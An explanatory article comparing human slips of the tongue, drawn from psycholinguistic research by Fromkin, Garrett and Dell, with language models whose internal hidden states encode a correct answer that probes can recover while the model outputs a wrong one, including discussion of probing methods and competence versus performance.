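# Slips of the Tongue and Language Models That Encode a Right Answer but Give a Wrong One

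## What a slip, a lie and a model's internal answer are

A slip of the tongue is an error in which a speaker means to say one thing but says another. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes make an error that looks similar. The numbers a model computes while producing its answer encode the correct answer, but the model outputs a different one.

Ding and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They described a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model and asked it a Yes/No question whose answer in that world is Yes. The model answered No, as common sense about the real world suggests. On the same run, a small classifier they had trained on the model's internal numbers returned Yes.

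If a person had accepted the premise, worked out that the answer was Yes and then said No, listeners would suspect a slip or a lie. The model's No could be neither, since the classifier may have found information that was present in the model but was never the answer the model was about to give. Deciding which description fits depends on what a slip and a lie each require, and on what it means to find an answer inside a model.

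### Slips, mistakes and lies

Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, quotes a definition from Boomer and Laver, who had gathered more than a hundred slips from tape recordings. They define a slip as an "involuntary deviation in performance from the speaker's current phonological, grammatical or lexical intention". In one of the more than six hundred errors Fromkin collected, a speaker who meant "keep a tape" said "teep a cape". Another speaker said "the nipper is zarrow" instead of "the zipper is narrow".

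The word "involuntary" excludes puns and made-up spoonerisms, which Fromkin leaves aside. The word "current" matters more here because it ties the error to what the speaker intended at that moment, which is called the target. A slip has to deviate from a target, so it is not enough that the speaker knows the right word or would have used it on another day. With people the target is usually easy to establish. Fromkin asked speakers, where possible, what they had been thinking of saying, and some supplied the target unasked, like the one who said "pleasant", stopped, and said "I mean present slide".

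Other errors can produce the same words as a slip. Suppose a speaker says "The capital of Australia is Sydney", when the capital is Canberra. A speaker who doesn't know and guesses is ignorant. A speaker who has believed since school that the capital is Sydney has a false belief and reports it accurately. Both speakers say the word they mean to say. But a speaker who knows the capital is Canberra, means to say so, and says "Sydney" because the conversation has been about Sydney all evening has slipped. A slip can also produce a true sentence, as it would if the speaker with the false belief meant to say "Sydney" but said "Canberra".

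The classical malapropism, named after Mrs. Malaprop in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, is easy to confuse with a slip. Suppose a man says that after the flood officials had to "evaporate the city". If he thinks "evaporate" means what "evacuate" means, he said the word he intended but is wrong about its meaning. The fault is in his competence, meaning his knowledge of the language, so saying the sentence again more slowly would not remove it. If he knows both words and the wrong one came out, the same sentence is a slip. A listener cannot tell which it was from the sentence alone.

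The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. A true statement can therefore be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. *Lying and Deception* notes that some philosophers do not require an intention to deceive.

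A liar and a person who slips both know that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and both say "Sydney", but only the liar chooses the wrong word. This limits what the smoking example can establish. Evidence that a model has the correct answer inside it counts against ignorance, but even strong evidence of this kind is not enough by itself to distinguish a slip from a lie.

### How a language model gets from a prompt to a word

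In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It does this by assigning a probability to every possible next word. In their example, after the text "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

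The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy is 27 tokens.

A language model also answers questions by predicting the next token. To find out whether a sentence is favorable, Jurafsky and Martin suggest giving the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A Yes/No question works the same way, with "Yes" and "No" as the two candidates.

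*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes these probabilities. The program first replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to every list. An attention block adds information from the text up to that position, and then a feedforward block adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. The list at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In a mid-sized model, it holds a few thousand numbers.

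The model computes the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Information about the question in earlier layers can affect the next token only through that state.

The last steps, from the final hidden state to a chosen word, are the readout. The model multiplies the state by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, called its logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

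p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Yes" is 2 higher than that of "No", then "Yes" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, or about 88 percent against 12 percent if no other token gets a noticeable share. The margin is the difference between the logits of the two answers.

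The last step is to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the one with the highest probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually with a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. With a margin of 2, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "Yes" from 88 to 73 percent, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 98 percent. *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, illustrates the extremes with two continuations of "The city of Paris is": "the capital of France" from greedy decoding, and "accordion Tuesday gravel" from sampling the whole distribution.

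So sampling can output a word that the model scored low, and one might call that a slip. But sampling does not explain the smoking example. Ding and Zhang compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly, without a random draw, so "No" had the higher score at the end of the calculation.

### How researchers find an answer in a hidden state

Nobody can look at a few thousand numbers and see a Yes in them. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something, such as the correct answer, from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

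p(Yes | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

To train it, researchers collect prompts whose correct answers they know, run the model on each one, and store the hidden state at one chosen layer and position. They then adjust the weights w and the constant b until the formula predicts the known answers well. They don't change the language model itself.

The probe is the same sort of calculation as the readout. For a question with two possible answers, the margin is also a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, namely the final one. The weights differ because the model's came from training on text, while the probe's came from the researchers' answer key. A probe and a readout can therefore give opposite answers, even from the same state. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) bases its measurements on this distinction. It calls a probe's accuracy on a set of hidden states "availability"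 and compares it with how well the model's own readout does on the same states.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training examples, so it has to be tested on prompts that weren't used in training. Ding and Zhang trained their probe on questions where the premise agrees with common sense, then froze its weights and applied it to questions like the smoking one, where the two conflict. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion follows from its premises, using 30 forms of argument, each written out in 20 subject areas. They trained the probe on 29 forms, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on every form. Another common check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's score reflects the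 probe's flexibility rather than anything about the model.

Papers report the results using two measures that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier gets right. If two answers are equally common, guessing gives 50 percent. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which uses a probe to predict whether answers are correct, defines AUC as the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one.

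Accuracy and AUC can differ widely. Suppose a model judges four conclusions, two valid and two invalid, and answers YES whenever its margin is above zero. The valid ones get margins of 5 and 4, and the invalid ones get 3 and 2. The model answers YES all four times and is right twice, so its accuracy is 50 percent. But both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the AUC of the margin is 1. AUC depends only on the order of the margins, while accuracy also depends on the cutoff between YES and NO.

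Villuri and colleagues found a real model in nearly this condition. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions in their main test, half of which were invalid:

| What they scored | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 50.0% | 0.5 |
| The margin between YES and NO | – | 0.887 |
| A linear probe on a hidden state | 89.8% | 0.964 |

Most of the information the probe detected had reached the model's logits, even though the model answered YES every time. The probe's AUC was 0.964, less than 0.08 above that of the logit margin. Comparing the probe's AUC with the answers' 50 percent accuracy would wrongly suggest that almost all of this information was hidden from the output. A baseline that used only word overlap reached an AUC of 0.759, so surface wording could account for a good part of the probe's score, but not all of it.

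All such work has two limits. First, probing requires access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers study models with public weights, which are often small. Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Second, as Villuri and colleagues note, decoding something from a hidden state does not show that the model uses it. Ding and Zhang use "encode" to mean that a probe recovers the answer, that its output flips when the question is reversed, and that comparable probes built on irrelevant material fail, and they do not claim human-style understanding.

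### What would make a readout failure a slip

A readout failure occurs when a model gives a wrong answer even though the correct one can be recovered from its hidden state. This definition does not require intention, which is central to the definition of a slip, so a readout failure is not necessarily a slip.

1. A target. The correct answer has to be the one the model was on course to give, in whatever sense a model can be on course to give an answer. A successful probe does not establish this, because the researchers' answer key determined what the probe would look for. Nor can anyone settle it as Fromkin did, by asking the speaker, since the model's reply would be one more output in need of explanation.

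2. A route on which the target was lost. There has to be a sequence of steps leading from the target towards the output, and a point along it where something else took the target's place. If the calculation was heading for No from the start, and the information that favored Yes simply lay unused, then nothing went astray.

3. A slip-like pattern of errors. Human slips are occasional and far from random. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that nouns typically replace nouns, and that consonants replace consonants. This condition is a matter of evidence and not of definition, since Boomer and Laver's wording would admit a slip of any shape. Still, if a model's errors looked nothing like a speaker's, there would be less reason to suppose that a similar process produced them. Answering YES 1,200 times out of 1,200 is not an encouraging start.

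4. A standard by which the system itself could count the output as wrong. The speaker who said "the nipper is zarrow" missed a target of his own. A model's answer may be wrong only by the researchers' key. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and that a model need not represent it at all. The results there fit the argument. Hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by about 3 percentage points at most, which is within the noise. They improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points over a baseline that used only the prompt's words. Refusing is something the model itself does, so its internal numbers have to reflect it, and the same is not true of being right. A slip does not require the system to represent the truth,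 however. It would be enough if something in the model could register that the output and the target do not match.

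## How people come to say a word they did not intend

To say "cat", a speaker needs a thought to express, a word for it, the sounds of that word in the right order, and the tongue and lip movements that produce them. A slip can begin at more than one of these steps. Nobody can observe the steps directly, so linguists have inferred much of the process from speakers' errors.

### From a thought to a spoken word

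In the model that Fromkin built from her collection, the speaker first forms a meaning. The speaker then gives it a grammatical structure, whose slots carry features of meaning but no words yet, and sets the intonation. Next, the speaker searches the mental lexicon, the store of words, for a word and its sounds to fill each slot. Finally, the sound rules of the language adjust the string, which becomes commands to the muscles.

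Some errors begin when two messages compete and the one the speaker meant to keep back gets into the sentence. Butterworth, in *Speech errors*, retells a case that Rudolf Meringer and Karl Mayer published in 1895. A man was describing events that he privately considered *Schweinereien*, or disgusting (literally "piggish"). He meant to say, mildly, that certain facts had come to light, using the word *Vorschein*. Instead he said "Vorschwein", which contains the German word for pig, and he confirmed afterwards that he had been thinking of the ruder term.

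Other errors arise when the speaker has settled on a message and is choosing a word for it. One of Fromkin's speakers began "I really like to" and changed it to "hate to get up in the morning". Both verbs are about desire and differ in one feature, so a small error in matching features is enough to pick the wrong one. Another speaker said "bottle of page five" for "bottom of page five". The similar sound of the two words can explain this error, but their meanings cannot. Fromkin suggested that the lexicon keeps similar-sounding words close together, and that the speaker looked in the right place but picked a nearby word.

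In a blend, the speaker combines parts of two words, either of which would have been acceptable. It is an error only because the speaker did not mean to combine them. One speaker who said "She's a real swip chick" explained, when asked, that "swip" came from "swinging" and "hip". Alderete, Baese-Berk and colleagues compared 106 blends with 1,094 word substitutions, mostly from podcasts, in *A New Corpus of Lexical Substitution and Word Blend Errors* (2023). The two words were synonyms in 36 percent of the blends but in only 8 percent of the substitutions, which fits the idea that a blend starts with two ways of saying the same thing.

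People can choose the right words and still misplace their sounds. Sometimes they swap two sounds, as when "in the past few weeks" became "in the fast pew weeks". More often they say a single sound too early, as in "alsho share" for "also share". That speaker had the "sh" ready before reaching "share", so people must prepare sounds somewhat in advance. They can also repeat an earlier sound, as in "gave the goy" for "gave the boy". The results nearly always follow the sound patterns of the language. Fromkin quotes a slip credited to the Reverend Spooner, who gave spoonerisms their name, in which "sphinx in moonlight" became "minx in spoonlight". An exact swap would have produced "sfoonlight", but English words rarely begin with "sf".

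Slips of the tongue can arise while a speaker is still planning what to say, before the tongue moves. In one of Fromkin's examples, a speaker who meant to say "a current argument" said "an arrent curgument". The "k" sound had moved, and the article had changed from "a" to "an" to suit "arrent", a nonword the speaker never planned to say. So the sound must have moved before the speaker settled the form of the article, and well before any muscle received a command. People also report slips when they recite tongue twisters silently.

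### Garrett's evidence for two stages

Fromkin's examples suggest an order of events, but a few well-chosen examples could suggest many orders. In *The Analysis of Sentence Production*, Garrett (1975) argued from counts, drawing on about 3,400 errors that he and his colleague S. R. Shattuck had gathered over three and a half years. He concentrated on exchanges, in which two elements trade places. He reasoned that the speaker must have been handling both elements at the same time, and that whatever they have in common shows what kind of information mattered at that point.

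Word exchanges and sound exchanges differ sharply. The first row of counts below comes from Garrett's collection. The percentages in the last row come from his later work, as reported by Bock and Levelt (1994).

| | Word exchanges | Sound exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "murder is a form of suicide" for "suicide is a form of murder" | "nife lite" for "night life" |
| The two words belong to the same grammatical class | 84 of 97 | 23 of 119 |
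| The exchange stays within one phrase | 19% | 87% |

When speakers swap whole words, nouns replace nouns and verbs replace verbs, often across some distance. Sound swaps usually involve neighboring words, and the grammatical class of those words hardly matters. Butterworth gives less extreme figures from Garrett's 1980 work, but the gap is still large. The two words belonged to the same grammatical class in 85 percent of word swaps and 39 percent of sound swaps.

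Garrett concluded that speakers plan a sentence in two stages. At what he called the functional level, they choose words and decide what role each will play, such as subject or object, across several phrases at once. At the positional level, they put the words and their sounds in order. A speaker who says "murder is a form of suicide" has picked the right two words but swapped their roles.

Errors in which two words swap places but their grammatical endings stay put support the second level. One speaker said "She's already trunked two packs", meaning "packed two trunks", so that "trunk" picked up the past tense and "pack" the plural. Garrett took this to mean that the endings belong to a frame, which the speaker builds separately and then fills with content words. By this point, the speaker's intention therefore specifies a tense and a number as well as two words, and most of it survives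 the error.

All these counts depend on somebody hearing the error and writing it down. Fromkin admitted that many errors happen when a collector cannot note them and that others go unheard. Garrett wrote that he rarely noticed vowel errors unless two vowels had traded places, and that he and his closest colleagues had made a large share of the errors in the collection. These problems make it risky to say that one type of slip is more common than another. They weaken the two-stage argument less, because collectors could have produced Garrett's result by accident only if they had overlooked word exchanges that put a noun where a verb should be, which are easy to notice because they make a sentence ungrammatical.

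### Errors that cross the stages

When people say a wrong word that is close in meaning to the one they intended, the two words also sound alike more often than chance would predict. This should not happen if people chose words purely by meaning and grammar and found the sounds only afterwards. A substitution related to the intended word in both meaning and sound, such as "rat" for "cat", is called a mixed error. In *Word Production*, Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim mention that Joe Biden, when he was vice president, referred to the pope as the "president". The two words both start with "p" and name people who hold high office.

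Alderete and colleagues found that 57 of their 1,094 word substitutions, or 5.2 percent, were related to the intended word in both meaning and sound. Earlier research had put the chance rate below 0.5 percent. Dell and Reich, in *Stages in sentence production*, found the same pattern in an earlier collection. They also found lexical bias, meaning that when sounds move, the result is a real word more often than chance predicts. A process that only puts sounds in order should not favor slips that form real words, such as "darn bore" for "barn door", over slips that do not.

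Butterworth found a similar problem in Fromkin's own blends. Speakers blend two words because both express the meaning, so the words need not sound alike. But of the 65 pairs he examined, 40 had the same syllable pattern, and only 14 differed on all three of his main measures of sound similarity. He had no figures for how alike two arbitrary words are, so this is weaker evidence than the mixed errors. He thought it enough to doubt a strict sequence of stages, and proposed processes that run in parallel and check one another.

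### Dell's spreading-activation model

Gary Dell's model keeps the two steps but lets information pass between them in both directions. It is a network of units in three layers, with features of meaning at the top, words in the middle and speech sounds at the bottom. Each unit has a numerical level of activity, called its activation. The unit for "cat" has links to features such as "animal" above it and to the sounds "k", "a" and "t" below it, and every link carries activation both ways.

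The model names a picture of a cat in two steps. First, the features of a cat receive a jolt of activation, which spreads through the network for a fixed time. The model then selects the most active word of the required grammatical class, here a noun. Second, the selected word receives another jolt, large enough to outweigh most of the remaining activation. Activation spreads again, and the model selects the most active sounds.

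Dell and colleagues describe the rule for updating each unit in words. In symbols it comes to this:

a_j(t+1) = (1 − d) · a_j(t) + Σ_i w_ij · a_i(t) + noise

Here a_j(t) is the activation of unit j at time t. A fraction d of that activation decays at each time step, so the first term is what remains. The sum adds up the activation of each unit i linked to j, multiplied by the weight w_ij of the link. The noise is a small random number, positive or negative.

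The following illustration uses invented numbers and a tiny network. Suppose half of each unit's activation decays per time step and every link has a weight of 0.1. "Cat" has three features: "animal", "furry" and "meows". "Dog" and "rat" each share "animal" and "furry", and the example leaves out whatever features only dogs or only rats have. "Mat" shares no features with "cat" but shares two sounds, as does "rat". The three features of "cat" start at 1 and everything else at 0. Without noise, the words develop as follows:

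| Time step | cat | rat | dog | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.255 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.010 |

At the third time step, "cat" keeps half of its 0.300, or 0.150. Its features are now at 0.32, 0.32 and 0.28, and a tenth of their total adds 0.092. Its sounds are at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.05, and a tenth of their total adds 0.013 as feedback. The total is 0.255, and the model correctly selects "cat".

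Noise at the third step can change which word the model selects. If the noise is −0.05 for "cat" and +0.05 for "dog", "cat" ends at 0.205 and "dog" at 0.220. The model then selects "dog" and retrieves its sounds correctly, so it produces the wrong word without mispronouncing it.

Noise of that size would be rare in a healthy speaker. If the noise on each word follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, "dog" overtakes "cat" about once in 750 attempts. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to about once in 15.

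The table also shows how mixed errors arise. "Rat" and "dog" receive the same amount of activation from the features of a cat, and they stay level until the third time step. By then the sounds "a" and "t", which "cat" has activated, are sending activation back to every word that contains them. This gives "rat" a lead of only 0.006 over "dog", but with the smaller amount of noise "rat" overtakes "cat" about once in 380 attempts, twice as often as "dog" does. A modest amount of feedback can therefore produce a large surplus of mixed errors.

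Lexical bias has the same source. Suppose a speaker means to say "cat", but noise during the second step makes the sound "m" more active than "k". The sounds "m", "a" and "t" together activate the word "mat", which sends activation back to all three and strengthens the error. If the stray sound had instead been a final "g", making "cag", no such word would have reinforced it.

The correct word, "cat", remains highly active even when the model says "dog". But "rat" and "dog" are also active on every run, including the many that end in "cat". "Cat" is the target because its meaning supplied the input, and nobody could learn that from the activation of the word units alone.

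### The serial alternative

Willem Levelt, Ardi Roelofs and Antje Meyer (1999) objected to basing a theory of speech on its rare errors. They wanted a model to explain how people normally get words right, and they tested theirs mainly on how long people take to name a picture. In a typical experiment, a person names a picture of a cat while ignoring a printed or spoken word. The word "dog" slows the answer more than an unrelated word does, and the delay is greatest when the word arrives just before the picture or together with it. Words that sound like the answer have their strongest effect when they arrive later. This timing suggests that people choose a word before finding its sounds.

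Their model, WEAVER++, makes that order strict. Dell and colleagues explain that no sounds become active until the model has selected a word, and that no activation flows back from sounds to words. The links are also labeled, so the model can check that the word "cat" names the concept to be expressed. Other active words delay the selection but are not selected themselves. WEAVER++ makes no errors while this check works, so to produce a slip, its designers have to let the check fail.

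A strictly serial model needs another explanation for mixed errors and lexical bias, and its defenders propose an editor, a process that checks planned speech before a person says it. If the editor compares each planned word with the target, such as "cat", it will catch "dog" more easily than "rat", because "rat" sounds more like "cat". If it blocks nonwords, real-word errors such as "darn bore" will get through more often. On this account, people plan dissimilar errors and nonwords just as often, but say them less.

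An experiment by Peterson and Savoy (1998) counts against the strict order. Participants named pictures, but on some trials a printed word appeared and they read it aloud instead. When the picture showed a couch, people were quicker to read "soda", which resembles "sofa", than an unrelated word. The effect appeared when the word came 150 milliseconds after the picture, but not at 50. Almost all participants called the object a couch, so the sounds of "sofa" must have become active even in people who were not going to say it.

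According to Dell and colleagues, researchers now generally accept that some activation reaches the sounds before a person has settled on a word. Researchers still disagree about whether activation also flows back from sounds to words. Dell is involved in that dispute, but he and his co-authors grant that an editor accounts for at least part of lexical bias. The feedback and editor explanations are more similar than they look, since in both, something about whole words affects the sounds before the speaker says anything.

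### How often people slip

*Speech error and tip of the tongue diary for mobile devices* (Vitevitch, Siew and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that adults make about one slip per 1,000 words. Alderete and colleagues directly measured the rate of one type of slip, substitutions of nouns, verbs or adjectives. Nine trained collectors, who could replay the recordings, found on average about three of these per hour of listening.

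Such substitutions make up roughly 11 percent of the errors in the database they used. If that share holds, slips of all types would come to about 27 an hour. At 150 words a minute, that is one in every 330 words, or three times the older estimate. The calculation is rough, but people who can listen twice would be expected to catch more slips. The true number may be higher still, because a listener has little reason to suspect an error when a speaker says "house" for "home".

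### Producing slips in the laboratory

People who collect natural slips have to infer what the speaker meant to say, or ask. In 1975 Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay published a technique for knowing it in advance, called SLIP (Spoonerisms of Laboratory-Induced Predisposition). Participants silently read pairs of words, each shown briefly, and at a signal they say the latest pair aloud. Several pairs in a row begin with the same two sounds in the same order, such as "barred dorm" and "bought dog". The next pair, "darn bore", reverses that order. A participant who has got used to "b" followed by "d" may say "barn door" instead.

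With this technique, Baars and his colleagues confirmed lexical bias under controlled conditions. People were more likely to exchange two sounds when the exchange made real words. Because the experimenters chose every word pair, the result cannot be due to listeners noticing some errors more readily than others.

The technique yields few slips, even though it pushes people towards a particular error. Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues (2023), in *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, ran a French version with 55 students in Brussels. Each student completed 64 critical trials, with three preparatory pairs before each target. Every pair appeared for 800 milliseconds, and the students believed they were taking a memory test. In 3,520 trials they produced 37 spoonerisms, or about 1 percent, and only 10 of those were complete exchanges. The other 27 changed only one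 of the two sounds, as in "bad bug" for "mad bug". Four other studies that the paper lists had yields between 0.7 and 6.5 percent.

### Freud's explanation

Sigmund Freud thought that slips had a hidden motive and revealed a thought the speaker was trying to suppress. The man who said "Vorschwein" partly fits this description, since he was holding back a ruder word, but he knew he was doing so. Freud's distinctive claim was that the interfering thought is often unconscious, and that even ordinary-looking slips have such a source. Butterworth describes Andrew Ellis's attempt to reclassify Freud's examples. Of 85 errors from spontaneous speech, 51 were word substitutions, and in almost all of those the wrong word resembled the right one in meaning, sound or both. The mechanisms that produce "rat" for "cat" would explain these substitutions without a hidden motive.

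With the SLIP technique, experimenters can build word pairs that become rude when their first sounds are swapped. Motley and his colleagues found that people made fewer of these slips than neutral ones, and inferred that a mental editor catches embarrassing phrases before they are spoken. Thieffry and colleagues did not find this difference. Their students made 21 taboo slips and 16 neutral ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. But 30 of the 37 times that students said nothing were on taboo trials, which suggests that some caught themselves at the last moment.

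Thieffry and colleagues still favor a psychoanalytic reading. The 30 students who scored higher on a questionnaire about presenting oneself favorably made 26 slips, and the other 25 students made 11. Two further tests, which the researchers interpret as measures of psychological defenses, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how often students slipped. This is weak support for Freud, because the questionnaire had poor reliability in this sample and the two tests did not predict taboo slips in either group, though suppressed thoughts ought to matter most there. The researchers also did not establish what any particular student wished to say or hide. The results may mean only that some kinds of people slip more often than others.

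### When the word does not come

Sometimes a speaker has a word in mind but cannot say it. Vitevitch and colleagues give the example of someone trying to name the thing on a submarine for looking above the water. "Microscope" and "telescope" come to mind, but not "periscope". Psychologists call this a tip-of-the-tongue state. The speaker may know the word's first sound, its number of syllables or, in a language whose nouns have gender, its gender. Dell and colleagues describe such a speaker as stuck between the two steps, having selected the word but unable to retrieve its sounds.

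When a speaker makes a slip of the tongue, the wrong word comes out as fluently as the right one would have, and the speaker notices afterwards or not at all. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, by contrast, the speaker knows that retrieval has failed and says so instead of giving a wrong answer. The speaker can also reject a wrong word, such as "microscope", without being able to produce the right one. A person can therefore have a specific word in mind, and test candidates against it, while most of its sounds are still missing.

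## Competence and performance in people and in language models

A speaker who is stuck on "periscope" still knows the word and will usually recognize it as soon as somebody else says it. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky gave the standard description of this kind of gap, separating competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge under the limits of memory and attention. The distinction seems to fit a model whose hidden state encodes the right answer while its output gives a wrong one, but researchers disagree about what should count as competence in a model.

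### What a failure shows about a person

English speakers easily understand "The cat that the dog chased meowed". The same rule lets a writer put a second clause inside the first, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", but most readers then lose track of who did what. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition attribute this to the limits of working memory, because readers have to keep three nouns in mind before reaching a verb, and people who get more time often work the sentence out.

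*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) measured how hard people find sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". Participants saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words a second, and then had five seconds to answer a question about it. They answered only 32.3 percent of the questions about these sentences correctly. These native speakers were short of time and could not look back, so their wrong answers are poor evidence that they don't know how relative clauses work.

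An error under such conditions is therefore poor evidence of missing knowledge, as is an error someone makes when tired or distracted. Showing that the knowledge is present requires other evidence, because the error doesn't show that either.

Competence and good performance can each occur without the other, which psychologists call a double dissociation. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of one student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. They complain that people who study language models usually consider only success without competence. When a model succeeds, these researchers look for a shortcut that would explain the success away, but when it fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability.

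*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarizes a 2020 warning from the psychologist Chaz Firestone that people and machines may score differently because researchers test them differently. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which one team found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

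### When an excuse is a good one

Someone who has decided that a model understands arithmetic could call every wrong sum a "performance error", and then no result would count against the claim. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend attributing some mental states to language models, but they accept that anyone who still credits a model with an ability after it fails needs a better explanation of the failure than that the model lacks the ability.

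Grzankowski and colleagues use the example of counting the r's in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. The tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the letters one by one. They compare this to a problem of perception. If the model can count and the tokens are in its way, it should do better when the letters are separated by spaces. If it still fails, tokenization is a much weaker excuse for the error.

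The claim that a failure is a performance error is testable if it specifies an obstacle whose removal should reveal the ability. But removing the obstacle must not also supply the ability. If the anxious student passes in a quiet room with the textbook open, we learn little about what the student knew. Lampinen's worked examples raise this worry because they may have taught the models something beyond what the task was. Amouyal and colleagues guarded against it in their own tests of language models by keeping the difficult sentence types out of the examples in the prompts.

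### Sentence probabilities and prompted answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it also gives one to any whole sentence. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over the sentence's tokens:

log P(sentence) = Σ_i log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1))

Researchers can test a model's grammar without asking it a question. They take a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and check which one the model gives the higher probability. They can also put both sentences in a prompt, ask which is better English, and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the answer.

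Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct probability measurement on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They used 735 minimal pairs for grammar, 395 for plausibility ("The archer released the arrow" against "The archer released the interview"), and 606 texts whose last word the models had to predict. For each item they measured the probabilities directly and tried three wordings of a prompt. The direct measurement nearly always did best. The prompted results correlated less with the direct ones as the task and its prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction.

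Hu and Levy suggest that if models have a competence, it lies in the probabilities they assign to strings, and that their answers to prompts are performance. A model may give "has" a higher probability than "have" and still fail to use this when it has to answer a prompt with "1" or "2".

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. In one version of the grammar test, the prompt showed a single sentence and asked for Yes or No. A model that always answers Yes, as Qwen3-0.6B did in the logic test, scores only 50 percent, however informative its margins are. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences avoids this problem because it needs no fixed cutoff. When Hu and Levy's prompts also showed both sentences, accuracy rose for every model that did better than chance.

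Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 newer models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, on how stress affects a sentence's meaning. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend and nothing to anyone else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs like this and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals and italics.

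Comparing sentence probabilities picked the right sentence more often than chance in all 17 models, and in the small ones it also did better than prompting, as Hu and Levy would expect. But the largest Gemma 4 model chose correctly 95.3 percent of the time when a prompt showed it both sentences, far more often than when its sentence probabilities were compared. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce stress marks unprompted, which lowers the probability of any sentence that contains them and obscures the difference between the good sentence and the bad one. When the marks are in the prompt, the model does not have to produce them.

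To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual marks with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell under both methods, but less for prompts that showed both sentences. These prompts now did significantly better than sentence probabilities in twelve comparisons, up from five. So sentence probabilities can also understate what a model can do. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that prompts generally did better, in a test of scalar inferences such as the step from "some" to "not all".

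Pasternak loosely compares the two methods to production and comprehension in people, and suggests that both belong to a model's command of language. This seems more plausible than equating competence with either one, because which method gives better results depends on the model and the material.

### Hidden states and outputs

A sentence's probability is still an output, because it comes from the model's logits. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for competence in the hidden states. It calls tests of a model's output "psycholinguistic" and probing "neurolinguistic", by analogy with using brain recordings to decode what a person hears.

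They studied the base and chat versions of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. A chat version has had extra training in following instructions. He and colleagues ran each sentence of a minimal pair through the model, took the hidden state at its last token, and trained a probe to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. They then trained a second probe on random numbers in place of the hidden states, and used its score to correct the first:

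corrected score = probe score × 2 × (1 − random score)

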